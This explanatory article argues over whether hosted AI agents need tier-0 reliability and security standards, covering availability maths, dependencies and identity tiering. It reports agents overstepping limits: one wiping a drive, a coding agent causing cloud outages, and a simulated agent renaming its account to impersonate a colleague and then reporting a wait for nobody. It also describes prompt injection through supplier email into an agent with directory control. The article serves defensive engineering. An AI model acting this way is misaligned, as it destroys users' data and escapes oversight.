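# Hosted AI agents as critical infrastructure: reliability, durability and security requirements

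## What a hosted agent is and what tier 0 means

A hosted AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own actions, runs on a provider's or a company's servers, and keeps working after its user disconnects. The user sets a task and comes back hours or weeks later to finished work, a question or a failure. Meanwhile, the agent may run code, read documents, send messages and spend money, using passwords and keys its owner supplied. Because agents do so much of this unsupervised, some engineers argue that they should meet the standards organisations keep for their most critical systems, which many organisations label "tier 0".

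### The agent loop and the parts around it

In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), Kiran Prakash, a director at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a hosted agent called Stock Replenisher that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When stock of a part falls below a reserve level, the agent gets quotes, picks a supplier and asks the procurement manager to approve the price. The manager takes two days. The agent then places the order and tracks it for three weeks, until the goods arrive. It spends nearly all of those 23 days waiting, with short bursts of activity. During that time, the supplier may raise the price after the order has gone in, ask a question or never answer. The agent's own process may restart, a call to the supplier may fail, and a message may arrive late, twice or not at all.

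Each burst of activity consists of one or more passes through the agent loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the simplest form of the loop, in which a program requests the next action from the model, runs the tool the model picks, returns the result and starts again. When Anthropic opened its models to developers in 2023, there was no such loop. A developer sent a prompt, the model returned text, and the developer's own program determined what happened next.

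Suppose the stock-ordering agent is collecting quotes. The harness, which is ordinary software, puts together the text the model needs: the goal, the available tools and what has happened so far. The model returns a request to use a tool, such as one that emails a supplier. The harness passes the request on, and the tool, not the model, sends the email. The harness then stores the result and calls the model again. The agent can therefore affect things only through tools, and many tools need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission.

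The other two parts are the session log and the sandbox. The session log is an append-only record of everything that happened in the run, which the harness can add to but never rewrites. The sandbox is a confined environment where the agent runs code and edits files, for instance to compare quotes in a spreadsheet. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's own hosted service, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back.

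The session log is separate from the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take in at one call. A run of several weeks can outgrow the window. The harness then has to summarise or drop older material, and it is hard to predict which details a later step will need. Anthropic keeps the full log outside the window so that the harness can fetch any part of it.

Anthropic's engineers originally put the log, the harness and the sandbox together in one container, a lightweight walled-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. When a session hung, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet or a dead container. They could not simply open the container and look, because it often held user data.

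Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), which introduces a framework for long-running agents, defines the harness more broadly than Anthropic does, including the storage, the tools and the places where the tools run. Anthropic's narrower usage is more useful for thinking about failure because it separates the record from the program that writes it, so the program can crash and leave the record intact.

### What changes when the agent leaves the laptop

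An agent on a programmer's laptop can use the same model and loop as a hosted agent, but it needs less built around it. The files are already on the disk, the agent acts with the permissions of whoever is logged in, and its owner is usually sitting there. Earendil says that if the process running its own laptop agent dies, the person looks at what happened and tells the agent to continue.

An agent that runs on a laptop stops when the laptop is closed, as Cognition's *Devin in Windsurf* (2026) points out. Cognition sells a hosted agent and so has a reason to stress the contrast with local ones, but Earendil, which makes both, draws much the same distinction.

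Moving the agent to a server removes the limit, but also the free help. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* describes the natural first attempt as putting a command-line agent in a container and giving it access to the company's code and tools. This works, but then problems of security, persistence and coordination appear. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a similar experience. Its first hosted agents ran on a pool of worker machines, each of which picked up an agent and ran it in a loop until it finished. This design carried over what worked on a laptop, but it was fragile because the model provider could have an outage or a machine could go down in the middle of a task.

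So somebody has to build what the laptop and its owner used to provide. The agent needs a workspace, and a rule for what happens to that workspace between runs. It needs a way to access other systems without exposing their passwords to the code it writes. Its history has to be stored where it will survive an interruption. Anthropic adds that when an agent has worked alone for an hour and done something surprising, an engineer must be able to reconstruct every step, a need that hardly arises when the owner is watching.

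The agent can do all this without running continuously for three weeks. *Long-running agents*, part of the documentation from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". While the procurement manager considers the price, the stock-ordering agent can exist only as stored data, and a server can wake it when the manager answers. By then, anything held only in the old process's memory, such as a variable or a running timer, is gone. One remedy is replay, in which the program runs again and receives the recorded results of its earlier steps.

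A laptop agent is not necessarily safer than a hosted one, because it can often reach everything its owner can, including private email and saved passwords. A company can give a hosted agent one narrow account for one job, but no one is there to notice when something goes wrong.

### Tier 0 as the services everything else needs

Engineers use "tier 0" in two senses, one from running services and one from security. "Critical infrastructure" is a separate category that governments define in law and that carries legal duties. A company can classify any system as tier 0 without changing its legal position.

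In service operations, tiers rank systems by how much depends on them. Marusiak's *How Atlassian does operational readiness* describes four tiers based on those at Atlassian, a workplace software company. Tier 3 holds internal tools, tier 2 business systems, and tier 1 the products that customers use. Tier 0 holds the "critical components that everything relies on". A component belongs in tier 0 if a tier-1 product cannot run without it, if customers cannot reach or sign up for the product without it, or if staff need it to operate the product. The last condition covers the tools for starting, stopping and updating a service, and those that show whether it is up.

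Atlassian requires a tier-0 service to pass all eleven of its readiness checks before going live, compared with six for an internal tool. The checks cover areas such as tested backups, disaster recovery and access control. A tier-0 team must also have someone on call around the clock.

### Measuring availability and recovery

The tiers also have numerical targets. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, defines availability as the fraction of time that a service is usable. Engineers count the nines in the percentage, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. A service-level objective is a target for a measure such as availability, for example 99.9% over a quarter. A service-level agreement is a contract that sets consequences, such as a refund, for missing the target.

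The yearly figures below come from Google's *Availability Table*. The last column applies the same percentages to the 23 days of the stock order.

| Availability | Shorthand | Downtime in a year | Downtime in 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one nine | 36.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 99% | two nines | 3.65 days | 5.5 hours |
| 99.9% | three nines | 8.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| 99.95% | three and a half nines | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
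| 99.99% | four nines | 53 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

Cursor reports that the early beta of its hosted agents often operated at one nine.

Uptime is a poor measure of availability for a global service, because some part of the service is nearly always up. Google's *Embracing Risk* therefore defines availability as the share of requests that succeed. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target. The two measures give different results for the stock-ordering agent. An hour-long outage in the middle of the three-week wait may do no harm, while one failed request at the moment of ordering can leave the factory without parts. An order for the wrong part doesn't count as a failure under either measure. Google treats correctness as a separate indicator, important to track but usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility.

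Two more measures describe recovery after a failure. *RTO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the recovery time objective as how long a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. NIST's *RPO* defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which the organisation must recover its data. Engineers usually state it as the amount of recent data they can accept losing.

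Marusiak's example targets for tier 0 are 99.99% availability, less than one hour of lost data and restoration in under four hours. A single four-hour outage would use up more than four years of the downtime that 99.99% availability allows, so the restoration target has to be a limit for rare disasters and is little guide to normal service.

An allowance for lost data that is acceptable for many business records can be far too loose for an agent's record of actions it has already taken. Suppose the stock-ordering agent places an order, and the last hour of its log, which includes that order, is then lost. The supplier still has the order, but an agent that resumes from the log may well order again.

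### Tier 0 as control of everything else

The security sense of "tier 0" comes from Microsoft's guidance for Active Directory, which many organisations use to manage their accounts, groups and machines. *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin* (Loder, 2017) quotes the original definition, in which tier 0 includes every account, group or other asset with "direct or indirect administrative control" of the directory and everything in it. In UT Austin's adaptation, the *Permission Tier Model*, tier 1 is control of servers and business applications, and tier 2 is control of users' workstations. According to Robbins (2023), in *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security*, an attacker who captures a tier-0 system can grant themselves access to any other system.

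Counting indirect control can make tier 0 much larger, because control passes along a chain: if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. Loder, a Microsoft field engineer, starts with the domain controllers, the servers that run the directory, and traces what controls them. If they are virtual machines, the platform that hosts them is tier 0, and so are its storage and the people who administer either. If a central console controls the antivirus software on them, the console is tier 0 too. So is any machine on which someone uses a tier-0 credential. Some organisations may find that everything they own is tier 0, and Loder advises keeping the set as small as possible.

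How far the chain should reach is debatable. *What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023), written for the security company SpecterOps, finds Microsoft's wording ambiguous and proposes a shorter definition of tier 0 as the assets that control enterprise identities, plus their security dependencies. It relies on the clean source principle, which requires anything a system's security depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself.

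Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with "planes". In *Design an enterprise access architecture*, tier 0 becomes the control plane, which covers identity systems and the central enforcement of access decisions. Tier 1 becomes a management plane, for running IT across the organisation, and a data and workload plane, for business applications. The central rule in the *Enterprise access model* is that nothing in a lower plane may control a higher one, whether through an attack or through misuse of a legitimate process.

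In practice, the rule often restricts the more powerful account. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, an older version of the guidance, bars tier-0 administrators from logging on to ordinary workstations. A computer holds login secrets for whoever is using it, so an intruder already on the workstation could copy the administrator's secrets and use them to gain tier-0 access.

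A company's login service is usually tier 0 in both senses, but some systems qualify in only one. UT Austin lists a backup server in tier 0 because of what the server's administrators could control, though most other services would keep running if it were down for an afternoon. The two senses also call for different protections, which can conflict. Running extra copies of a service protects against outages, but each extra machine that holds a tier-0 credential gives an attacker another target.

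Microsoft now lists AI agents, along with users and applications, as ordinary routes by which work reaches an organisation's systems, outside the control plane. The stock-ordering agent fits that description if it can only request quotes and place orders. If it also has an account in the directory's administrator group, then by Loder's reasoning it becomes tier 0, and so do the machine that uses the credential and the provider's staff who administer that machine.

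## The argument for tier-0 standards and the objections to it

The argument for holding hosted agents to tier-0 standards has four premises. Agents run unattended, so a failure can go unnoticed. They hold credentials for many systems, so an intruder who takes over one agent can reach all of those systems. People and companies come to depend on agents. Some of the actions agents take are irreversible. The conclusion is that an organisation should build, guard and monitor its agents as carefully as its login service.

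Each premise supports a different part of that conclusion. Dependence on agents is a reason for high availability and fast recovery, which is what tier 0 covers in service operations. The credentials agents hold are a reason for strict access control, which is what tier 0 covers in security. Unseen failures are a reason to monitor agents, and irreversible actions are a reason to add checks before an agent acts. An agent may need only some of these protections.

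### How well the premises hold

Cursor's experience supports the premise about unseen failures. Ma reports in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that a hosted agent missing part of the environment it needs often produces no crash or error message. Its work gets slightly worse, and the user may blame the model. An agent that stops to ask permission can also go unnoticed for hours. Cursor therefore prompts its hosted agents to act more independently than its local ones, which keeps the work moving but removes some of the pauses in which a person might have caught a mistake.

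Agents already have wide access to other systems. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that two personal agents for consumers, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot, can reach a user's email, logins and calendar. Companies are giving agents even more access. Semperis, which sells protection and recovery for identity systems, surveyed 1,100 IT and security professionals (Sivesind, 2026). In 29% of the organisations, agents already handled security help-desk requests such as password resets, and another 64% planned to allow it within a year. Only 32% of respondents were very confident that they could regain full control of their identity systems if an agent exposed administrative credentials.

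Software limits do not always prevent excessive access. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes a test that tried to assign 1,041 permissions to a Microsoft agent identity (an account made for an AI agent). Microsoft's system blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous or relevant to tier 0, and some had much the same effect as blocked ones. The test shows what an administrator could grant but did not measure what companies usually grant.

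The figures on dependence are large but harder to interpret. *How we set up our cloud agent environment* (Hogan and Saripalli) reports that hosted agents wrote roughly one in ten of the code changes merged into Cursor's codebase in December 2025, and more than half by mid-2026. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* reports that coding agents start over 30% of deployments (releases of new versions of a site or app) on its hosting platform. Three quarters of those come from Claude Code, which often runs on a programmer's own machine. More than 10 million consumers in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 2026, about two months after its launch, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened its Dots to subscribers on a cheaper plan in December.

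Atlassian's test for tier 0 is whether other important things stop working without the component, and heavy use doesn't show that they would. If Cursor's agents went down for a day, its engineers could presumably still write code, only more slowly. Meta's figure is a number of accounts, so it doesn't show how many people use the agent regularly or would be stuck without it. The premise is stronger for an agent like Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, if nobody at the factory is watching the stock levels.

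Some agent actions cannot be undone. Temporal, which sells software for long-running programs, cites a late-2025 incident in which a developer asked Google's Antigravity coding assistant to clear a project's cache folder and the assistant reportedly wiped the whole drive. The data was unrecoverable. Other actions are reversible in principle, but only if someone finds them. In one hypothetical case, a security agent makes 47 changes to a company's access policies in two hours, and an audit later finds that three of them created new problems. Before anyone can undo those three, they have to work out which they are and why the agent made them.

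### Who makes the argument

That last example comes from *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, in which the independent researcher Pathak gives one of the fullest versions of the engineering case. Like most engineers who make this case, Pathak does not call agents "tier 0". Sivesind uses the term, but for the identity systems that companies connect agents to. The tier-0 argument is therefore best understood as a combination of different people's claims about security and reliability.

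Pathak claims that production failures are "in most cases" software engineering failures, caused by a missing runtime rather than a weak model. A runtime is the layer that manages a program while it runs. An operating system does this for ordinary programs by stopping them from corrupting one another, limiting how much memory each can use and handling crashes. Popular agent frameworks help developers connect models to tools, but Pathak thinks they leave this layer out.

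Pathak lists six things a mature runtime should do:

- check each proposed action against safety rules before carrying it out;
- tell different failures apart, so that it retries a network timeout but refers a permissions error to a person;
- save the agent's state after each tool call;
- record which inputs and reasoning led to each action;
- enforce limits on resources such as model usage and calls to other services;
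- send data on the run to the monitoring tools that the operations team already uses.

None of these requires a better model. They also cover much more than keeping the agent running, which is relevant to critics' objection that crashes are the less serious problem.

In Pathak's main example, an agent audits a company's software for vulnerable components. A network fault garbles the reply to one of its queries, and the agent treats it as valid. It files reports on vulnerabilities that don't exist and ignores real ones. Pathak says the model performed correctly and the runtime should have rejected the reply. But a more careful model might have noticed that the data made no sense, so one could also call this a model failure. Pathak's scenarios are composites of patterns seen in several deployments, and the paper has no count of failures by cause. It makes a good case that ordinary software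 could prevent many agent failures, but it does not establish that most failures come from the runtime.

Cursor's account partly supports Pathak. Ma says the company repeatedly traced poor work to an incomplete environment, but adds that the environment mattered less a year earlier, because the models of the time couldn't make much use of it. As models improved, Cursor also removed some of the controls around them. Its harness used to double-check the agent's work after every task and force it to save its code changes, but the agent now decides more of this itself. So the right division of labour between model and runtime shifts as models improve, and some of today's safeguards may be temporary.

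Other engineers make parts of the same case. *Mission-Critical AI* (Sardana, 2026) treats models as unreliable components that need a reliable system around them. *The Case for Systems Engineering in the Agentic Era*, an engineer's blog post, combines the security and reliability arguments, calling for short-lived credentials, observable actions, saved progress and limited retries. Nishant Gupta, an engineering lead at Meta, argues in a talk summarised by AI Engineer that cloud infrastructure developed around short requests and known sequences of steps, while agents run for long periods and choose their steps as they go.

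Many advocates sell what they recommend. Temporal acknowledges that it sells durable execution, which records each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash without repeating it. Replit, a software company and Temporal customer, says in Temporal's marketing that it expects durable execution to become "table stakes" for long-lived agents. Yaron Schneider, who makes a similar case in TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, co-founded the infrastructure company Diagrid. IEEE Computer Society attributes many agent failures to immature engineering in its introduction to an interview with an employee of Crusoe, an AI cloud company. Cursor and Cognition sell hosted agents. Their commercial interest is a reason to ask these companies for numbers, but not to ignore them, because they also see more failures than most.

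### Why not just run the task again?

If an agent crashes while upgrading a software library, its owner can restart it and lose only some time and computing. Cognition concedes that for bounded work like this, an agent that makes a single pass and exits is enough. Sturdier hosting takes a lot of work to build. Cognition spent over a year on the small virtual machines that isolate its agents from one another, and more than nine months on the software that coordinates them. It also describes a large data-platform company that tried to build such a system and gave up because the work overwhelmed its infrastructure team.

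Schneider replies that rerunning has its own cost. If a ten-step task fails at step nine, starting over means paying again for the eight steps that succeeded. The extra cost depends on how often runs fail. Suppose one run in ten fails, always at the very end, and the agent starts again until it succeeds. The average task then takes 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, runs' worth of computing, which is 11% extra. If one run in a hundred fails, the extra is about 1%. Longer tasks are more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more, so durable execution saves little on short tasks and more as tasks get longer.

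A better reply is that a second run may repeat actions the first one took in the outside world. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production*, Angie Jones describes an agent that has filled in most of an online form when the page changes. If the agent starts again, it may submit an earlier step twice, and if it guesses where to continue, it may skip a required field. The stock-ordering agent can safely compare quotes again, and asking the procurement manager for approval a second time is only annoying. But once it has placed the order, a rerun could buy the parts twice.

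The objection therefore holds for agents that only read, or whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, but not once an agent has changed something that a second run would change again.

### Are wrong decisions a bigger problem than crashes?

An agent can run without a technical fault and still do the wrong thing. Jones describes a customer who wants a new shipping address on account 123. The support ticket contains a typo, and the agent updates account 132. The customer database records the update as successful because the agent had permission to change that account and the change went through. Sardana says many AI incidents are like this, in that the model stays in service while its output becomes increasingly wrong.

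Amazon has had more serious trouble. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused outages of a cloud service after engineers let it make changes with minimal oversight. The harm came from the agent's actions while it was running. Amazon's retail business later called engineers together to examine a series of outages, some involving AI coding tools, according to another *Financial Times* report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer.

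Even Temporal's story of the wiped drive supports this objection better than it supports Temporal's argument. Temporal presents the story as a failure to recover, but durable execution would have restored the agent's place in its task, not the developer's files. If the agent had crashed halfway through the deletion, durable execution would have let it resume and finish deleting. The developer needed a backup, or a rule that kept the agent out of the rest of the drive.

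Jones's answer is to let the model propose an action and have ordinary software decide whether to allow it. Before the address change goes through, a policy service compares it with what the customer approved. The agent's permission could also cover only one address change on account 123 and then expire. Jones would also put the stopping rules in this software, outside the model, so that the ticket goes to a person when the agent is uncertain and a kill switch works even in the middle of a plan.

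This works only if the system has a trustworthy record of what the customer wanted. If the mistyped ticket is the only record, the policy service will compare the change with the wrong account number and approve it. Many tasks also have no exact right answer to check against. Software can confirm that the stock-ordering agent chose an approved supplier and stayed under a price limit, but it can't easily confirm that the supplier was a good choice.

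The objection is a good reason not to equate tier 0 with uptime. Access control and tested backups are still justified, because both limit the damage from a bad decision as well as from a crash or an attack.

### Does sturdier hosting invite people to hand over more?

Hogan and Saripalli say that developers trust agents with more important work when the environment is healthy and the agents run reliably. For many tasks, Cursor's engineers now merge and deploy an agent's code without ever opening it on their own machines. Better infrastructure could thus leave total risk unchanged, or even raise it, if people respond by giving agents larger jobs and checking them less.

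Anthropic accepts a version of this and treats it as the reason to limit damage. Its engineers write about capping the "blast radius", meaning everything that one failure or compromise can damage, so that it becomes reasonable to deploy a more capable agent. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the blast radius of its Claude Mythos Preview model too high for release, but expected to release similarly capable models more widely as defences improved.

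The danger is that operators will trust an agent with more because it runs without crashing. Six months without a crash shows only that the hosting is good. The agent may never have faced a misleading invoice or a hostile email in that time, so its record gives little reason to trust it with larger payments. Blocking its access to the payments system does make it safer to leave unsupervised, because the block holds even when the agent errs.

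Weak hosting would not stop people from giving agents authority either. Some organisations in the Semperis survey already let agents reset passwords, although only about a third of all respondents were very confident of regaining control after a leak. Cursor's figures measure how much code agents write, not how much damage that code does, so they can't show whether greater reliability leads to more harm overall.

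### Can an agent that reads untrusted text belong in tier 0?

In Microsoft's access model, nothing in a lower plane may control a higher one. A supplier's email ranks below all the planes because anyone can send email. Suppose an agent that reads these emails also administers the company's directory. An attacker could email it a prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions. If it works, the attacker controls the agent and, through it, the directory, so the email has given an outsider control of tier 0 by the chain of control that Loder describes.

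This objection is a fairly direct inference from Microsoft's rule. If it is right, more servers or better crash recovery cannot make such an agent acceptable, because the problem is the combination of what it reads and what it can do.

The rule can also break without any hostile text. Shamir (2026) points out in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that an agent does not always act under the account that invoked it. An employee with few permissions may therefore be able to have an agent do something that their own account could not. The article announces a product for finding such attack paths.

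One possible reply is to tell the agent to distrust what it reads. Jones cites a controlled test in which a warning reduced the rate of one kind of contamination by untrusted material from 88.8% to 33.3%. That is a large improvement, but a rate of one third is still far too high for a system that controls everything else.

Alex Weinert, the chief product officer of Semperis, wants a human to approve sensitive tier-0 changes alongside the agent, because agents "can be socially engineered too". Weinert also wants agents to have no permanent privileges, only narrow access that is granted for a particular job and then expires. Human approval gives a person the final decision only if that person sees the actual change. Someone who sees only the agent's summary may approve what an attacker wanted.

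The simplest way to follow Microsoft's rule is to give no tier-0 permissions to agents that read outside text. The platform that runs the agents may belong in tier 0 even when no single agent does, because it stores their credentials and can start, stop or alter every one of them. Unlike an agent, the platform does not need to interpret a supplier's email and can pass the text along without acting on it.

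### Grading agents by the consequences of failure

A middle position is to set the standard for each agent by the harm its failure could cause. Pathak largely takes this view, despite the paper's sweeping title. Pathak says that a full runtime may be too much for a low-consequence internal tool with close human oversight, but that an unattended agent that can change live systems needs one. For teams not ready to build a runtime, Pathak suggests starting with four controls: checking the output of every tool, limiting the number of steps, cutting off calls to an outside service that keeps failing, and doing a trial run before any change. Six national cyber agencies are more cautious and recommend agents only for low-risk tasks.

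Pathak proposes sorting an agent's actions into reads, reversible changes and irreversible changes, and requiring human confirmation for all irreversible changes. This is a useful start, but reversibility alone is a poor measure of harm. The stock-ordering agent can't unsend a request for a quote, yet the request is harmless, and the agent would spend even more time waiting if it had to ask the procurement manager before sending each one. An order for the wrong parts may stop the factory for a week even if it can be cancelled. A sensible grade has to account for the size of the harm and how soon someone would notice it, as well as reversibility.

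The table applies this approach to three agents and a platform.

| System | Serious failure | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that upgrades software libraries, with human review | A wasted run | Output checks, a step limit and a rerun |
| Stock-ordering agent with a spending limit | A duplicate, wrong or missing order | Saved progress, protection against duplicates and approval of the order |
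| Agent that resets staff passwords | An attacker takes over an account | Access for one reset at a time, no power over administrators' accounts and independent identity checks |
| Platform that runs many customers' agents and holds their credentials | All the agents stop, or an intruder reaches every customer's accounts | Tier 0 in both senses |

The platform needs a higher grade than the agents on it because its failures affect all of them at once. If one person's Muse agent stops for an afternoon, the harm is usually slight. A platform flaw that exposed the email and logins of millions of users would be a disaster, even if their agents only booked restaurants.

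Grades also go out of date. An agent that begins by reading invoices may later gain permission to pay them, perhaps through a small change that nobody thinks of as a new deployment. To grade its agents at all, an organisation must know which ones it has and what they can reach. According to Sivesind, only 65% of organisations in the Semperis survey formally register and authorise AI identities in a central system, and 6% don't track them at all.

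## How failures add up over steps and dependencies

The risk an agent poses depends on how often it will fail as well as how much harm it could do. A long run is more likely to fail than any one of its steps, because each step can go wrong and the run needs several services to work at once.

### Many steps in a row

A run finishes only if every step succeeds. If a task takes n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the run finishes with probability pⁿ. *Durable Agents*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, gives the common example of an agent that succeeds at 95% of its steps and therefore completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, a 40-step run finishes 67% of the time.

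| Success per step | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% |

The formula also gives the success rate each step needs to meet a target for whole runs. For 99% of 40-step runs to finish, each step must succeed about 99.975% of the time, which allows about one failure in 4,000 steps.

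*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats pⁿ as only a baseline, because real steps are not independent. The formula can be too pessimistic, since an agent that notices a failed step can often repair it and still finish, or too optimistic, since one error may make the next more likely. The paper cites an older coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

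### Retries and outages

Now suppose the harness tries each step up to three times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, all three fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of finishing 40 steps is (1 − 0.01³)⁴⁰, which is above 99.99%. About one run in 25,000 fails, compared with one in three without retries.

The calculation works for brief, random faults such as a dropped network packet. It fails when the model provider has an outage, because three attempts made within ten seconds will all hit the same outage. Suppose one step in 200 hits an outage that outlasts its retries. Even if retries fix every other fault, the chance of finishing 40 steps is 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%. In practice the failures would also be clustered. Most runs would never encounter an outage, but an hour-long outage would stop every run in progress.

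Extra copies of a service can also fail together. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues at Google, 2017) gives the example of three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time. If the copies failed independently, the data would be available 99.9999999% of the time, or nine nines. Its actual availability is much better than three nines but far below nine, because some faults, such as the failure of a major network link, affect several copies at once.

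The remedy for an outage is to keep retrying until it ends. If an agent can wait, like the Stock Replenisher, which orders parts, a harness that gives up after ten seconds turns a harmless delay into a failed run. Waiting is less useful when an agent is answering a customer, and no retry is safe if it might place a second order.

### Dependencies in series

Each step may depend on several services at once: the model provider, the orchestrator (the software that starts and tracks runs), the sandbox and any outside tools the step uses. If any of them is down, the step fails. When the services fail independently, their combined availability is the product of their individual availabilities. With a model provider at 99.5% and the other three at 99.9% each, the combined availability is 0.995 × 0.999³, or 99.2%. That is about 70 hours of downtime a year, although no single service is down for more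 than 44 hours.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *Availability with dependencies* warns that this calculation gives only a rough order of magnitude. Some dependencies, such as internet routing, have no published availability. Shared causes of failure also distort the result. If all four services go down only when their shared cloud region does, their outages coincide, and total downtime is lower than the multiplication suggests. If a service and its backup share a cause of failure, downtime is higher than calculated because both can fail together.

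A fault in a service that an agent depends on can stop the agent even when its model is working. Anthropic (2026) reported that a fault at Microsoft in November 2026 caused its Microsoft 365 connector to return errors on many mail, calendar and search requests for nearly 25 hours. An agent that read suppliers' emails through the connector could have been stuck for a day. During an overlapping incident, some of Anthropic's scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. A late stock check usually does little damage, but if a check is skipped, nobody may notice that a part is running out.

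External tools vary widely in reliability. According to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), the code-hosting service GitHub averaged four to five incidents a month in early 2026, while the status page of the payments company Stripe listed almost none. An operator therefore has to calculate the combined failure rate for the specific tools an agent uses.

### The rule of the extra nine

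Google's engineers call a dependency critical if its failure makes the service that relies on it fail too. Their rule of thumb is that a critical dependency should offer one more nine of availability than that service, so a service that aims for 99.99% should have critical dependencies that each reach 99.999%.

Treynor and colleagues explain the rule with a downtime budget. An availability target of 99.99% allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Five critical dependencies, each 99.999% available, use about 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. If each dependency were only 99.99% available, they would together use about 263 minutes, five times the budget.

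Even 27 minutes of downtime a year leaves little time for repairs. In the example, the service has one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of it. Together these equal 1.6 complete outages, so each can last about 17 minutes. Monitoring takes two minutes to raise the alarm and the on-call engineer takes five to start work, which leaves ten for the repair. A team that needs half an hour to find out why its agents have stopped can't meet four nines with this many outages.

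How reliable each dependency must be depends on how many different things can bring down the service at the top, so a dependency of a dependency doesn't need two more nines than that service. If the orchestrator and the sandbox both rely on one cloud region, the region counts once.

When a dependency isn't reliable enough, the operator can make it less critical, such as by adding a fallback or designing the service to continue without an immediate reply. The second approach often suits hosted agents, because a short model outage only delays the work of an agent that can wait. The extra-nine rule applies fully only to agents that must act at once.

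### How available the model services are

The major model providers publish their availability over the previous 90 days. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls its models, from December 2025 to March 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API at about 99.05% in the 90 days to late April, which it describes as substandard for enterprise services. Anthropic reported a slightly better figure in June, and its August figure was higher still. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* recorded both companies' figures in early September.

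| Service | Period | Availability | Equivalent downtime in 90 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI APIs | 90 days to 4 September | 99.94% | 1.3 hours | Notebookcheck |
| Claude API | 90 days to late April | 99.05% | 21 hours | Uptime Institute |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June | 99.17% | 18 hours | Anthropic |
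| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August | 99.46% | 12 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude API | 90 days to 4 September | 99.5% | 11 hours | Notebookcheck |

An agent that needed the Claude API at every moment could not have been available more than about 99.5% of the time in the best of these periods, however good its own hosting was. The extra-nine rule gives a lower and more realistic target, because it allows the whole service ten times the downtime of any one dependency. Under this rule, a model service at 99.5% supports an agent service at 95%, and one at 99.94% supports 99.4%. Marusiak's account gives 99.99% as an example target for tier 0. By the same rule, an agent that could not wait or switch models would need a 99.999% model service to meet that target, and none of the API figures in the table is that high.

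The published percentages are also less exact than they look. OpenAI notes that its figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so a particular customer's availability may be higher or lower. On 4 September, its status page showed 100% availability over 90 days for its coding agent, Codex, although OpenAI had logged two hours of elevated errors affecting four Codex components the day before.

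The tracking site Pingoru measures the share of hours in which a provider had any incident open. In June 2026 the share was 54% for the OpenAI API (Pingoru, *OpenAI API Outage History*, 2026) and 52% for Anthropic (Pingoru, *Anthropic Outage History*, 2026). By August the shares had dropped to 1% and 5%. An open incident may affect only one model or a small share of requests, so these figures don't measure downtime. But an agent that depends on the affected model may be unable to work even when the provider's overall uptime barely changes. The operator's own log of failed calls is a better guide to how often this happens.

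A second provider can raise the ceiling on availability, but how much depends on whether the two providers' outages are independent. Notebookcheck gives 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, logged incidents at the two companies overlapped for 78 minutes. The two durations aren't strictly comparable because not every request failed during the overlap, and neither company named a cause. Google's Gemini had no official outage that day, so it would have helped customers who had chosen it as their backup. However, it is nearly impossible to tell from outside which providers share infrastructure.

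### Wrong decisions that a retry repeats

Wang and colleagues describe a run that failed even though every service worked, unlike the failures discussed so far, in which a service didn't respond. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

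As in Jones's example of the wrong customer account, nothing reported an error, so the harness did not retry. Even if someone notices a bad decision and reruns the step, the model may well make the same decision again.

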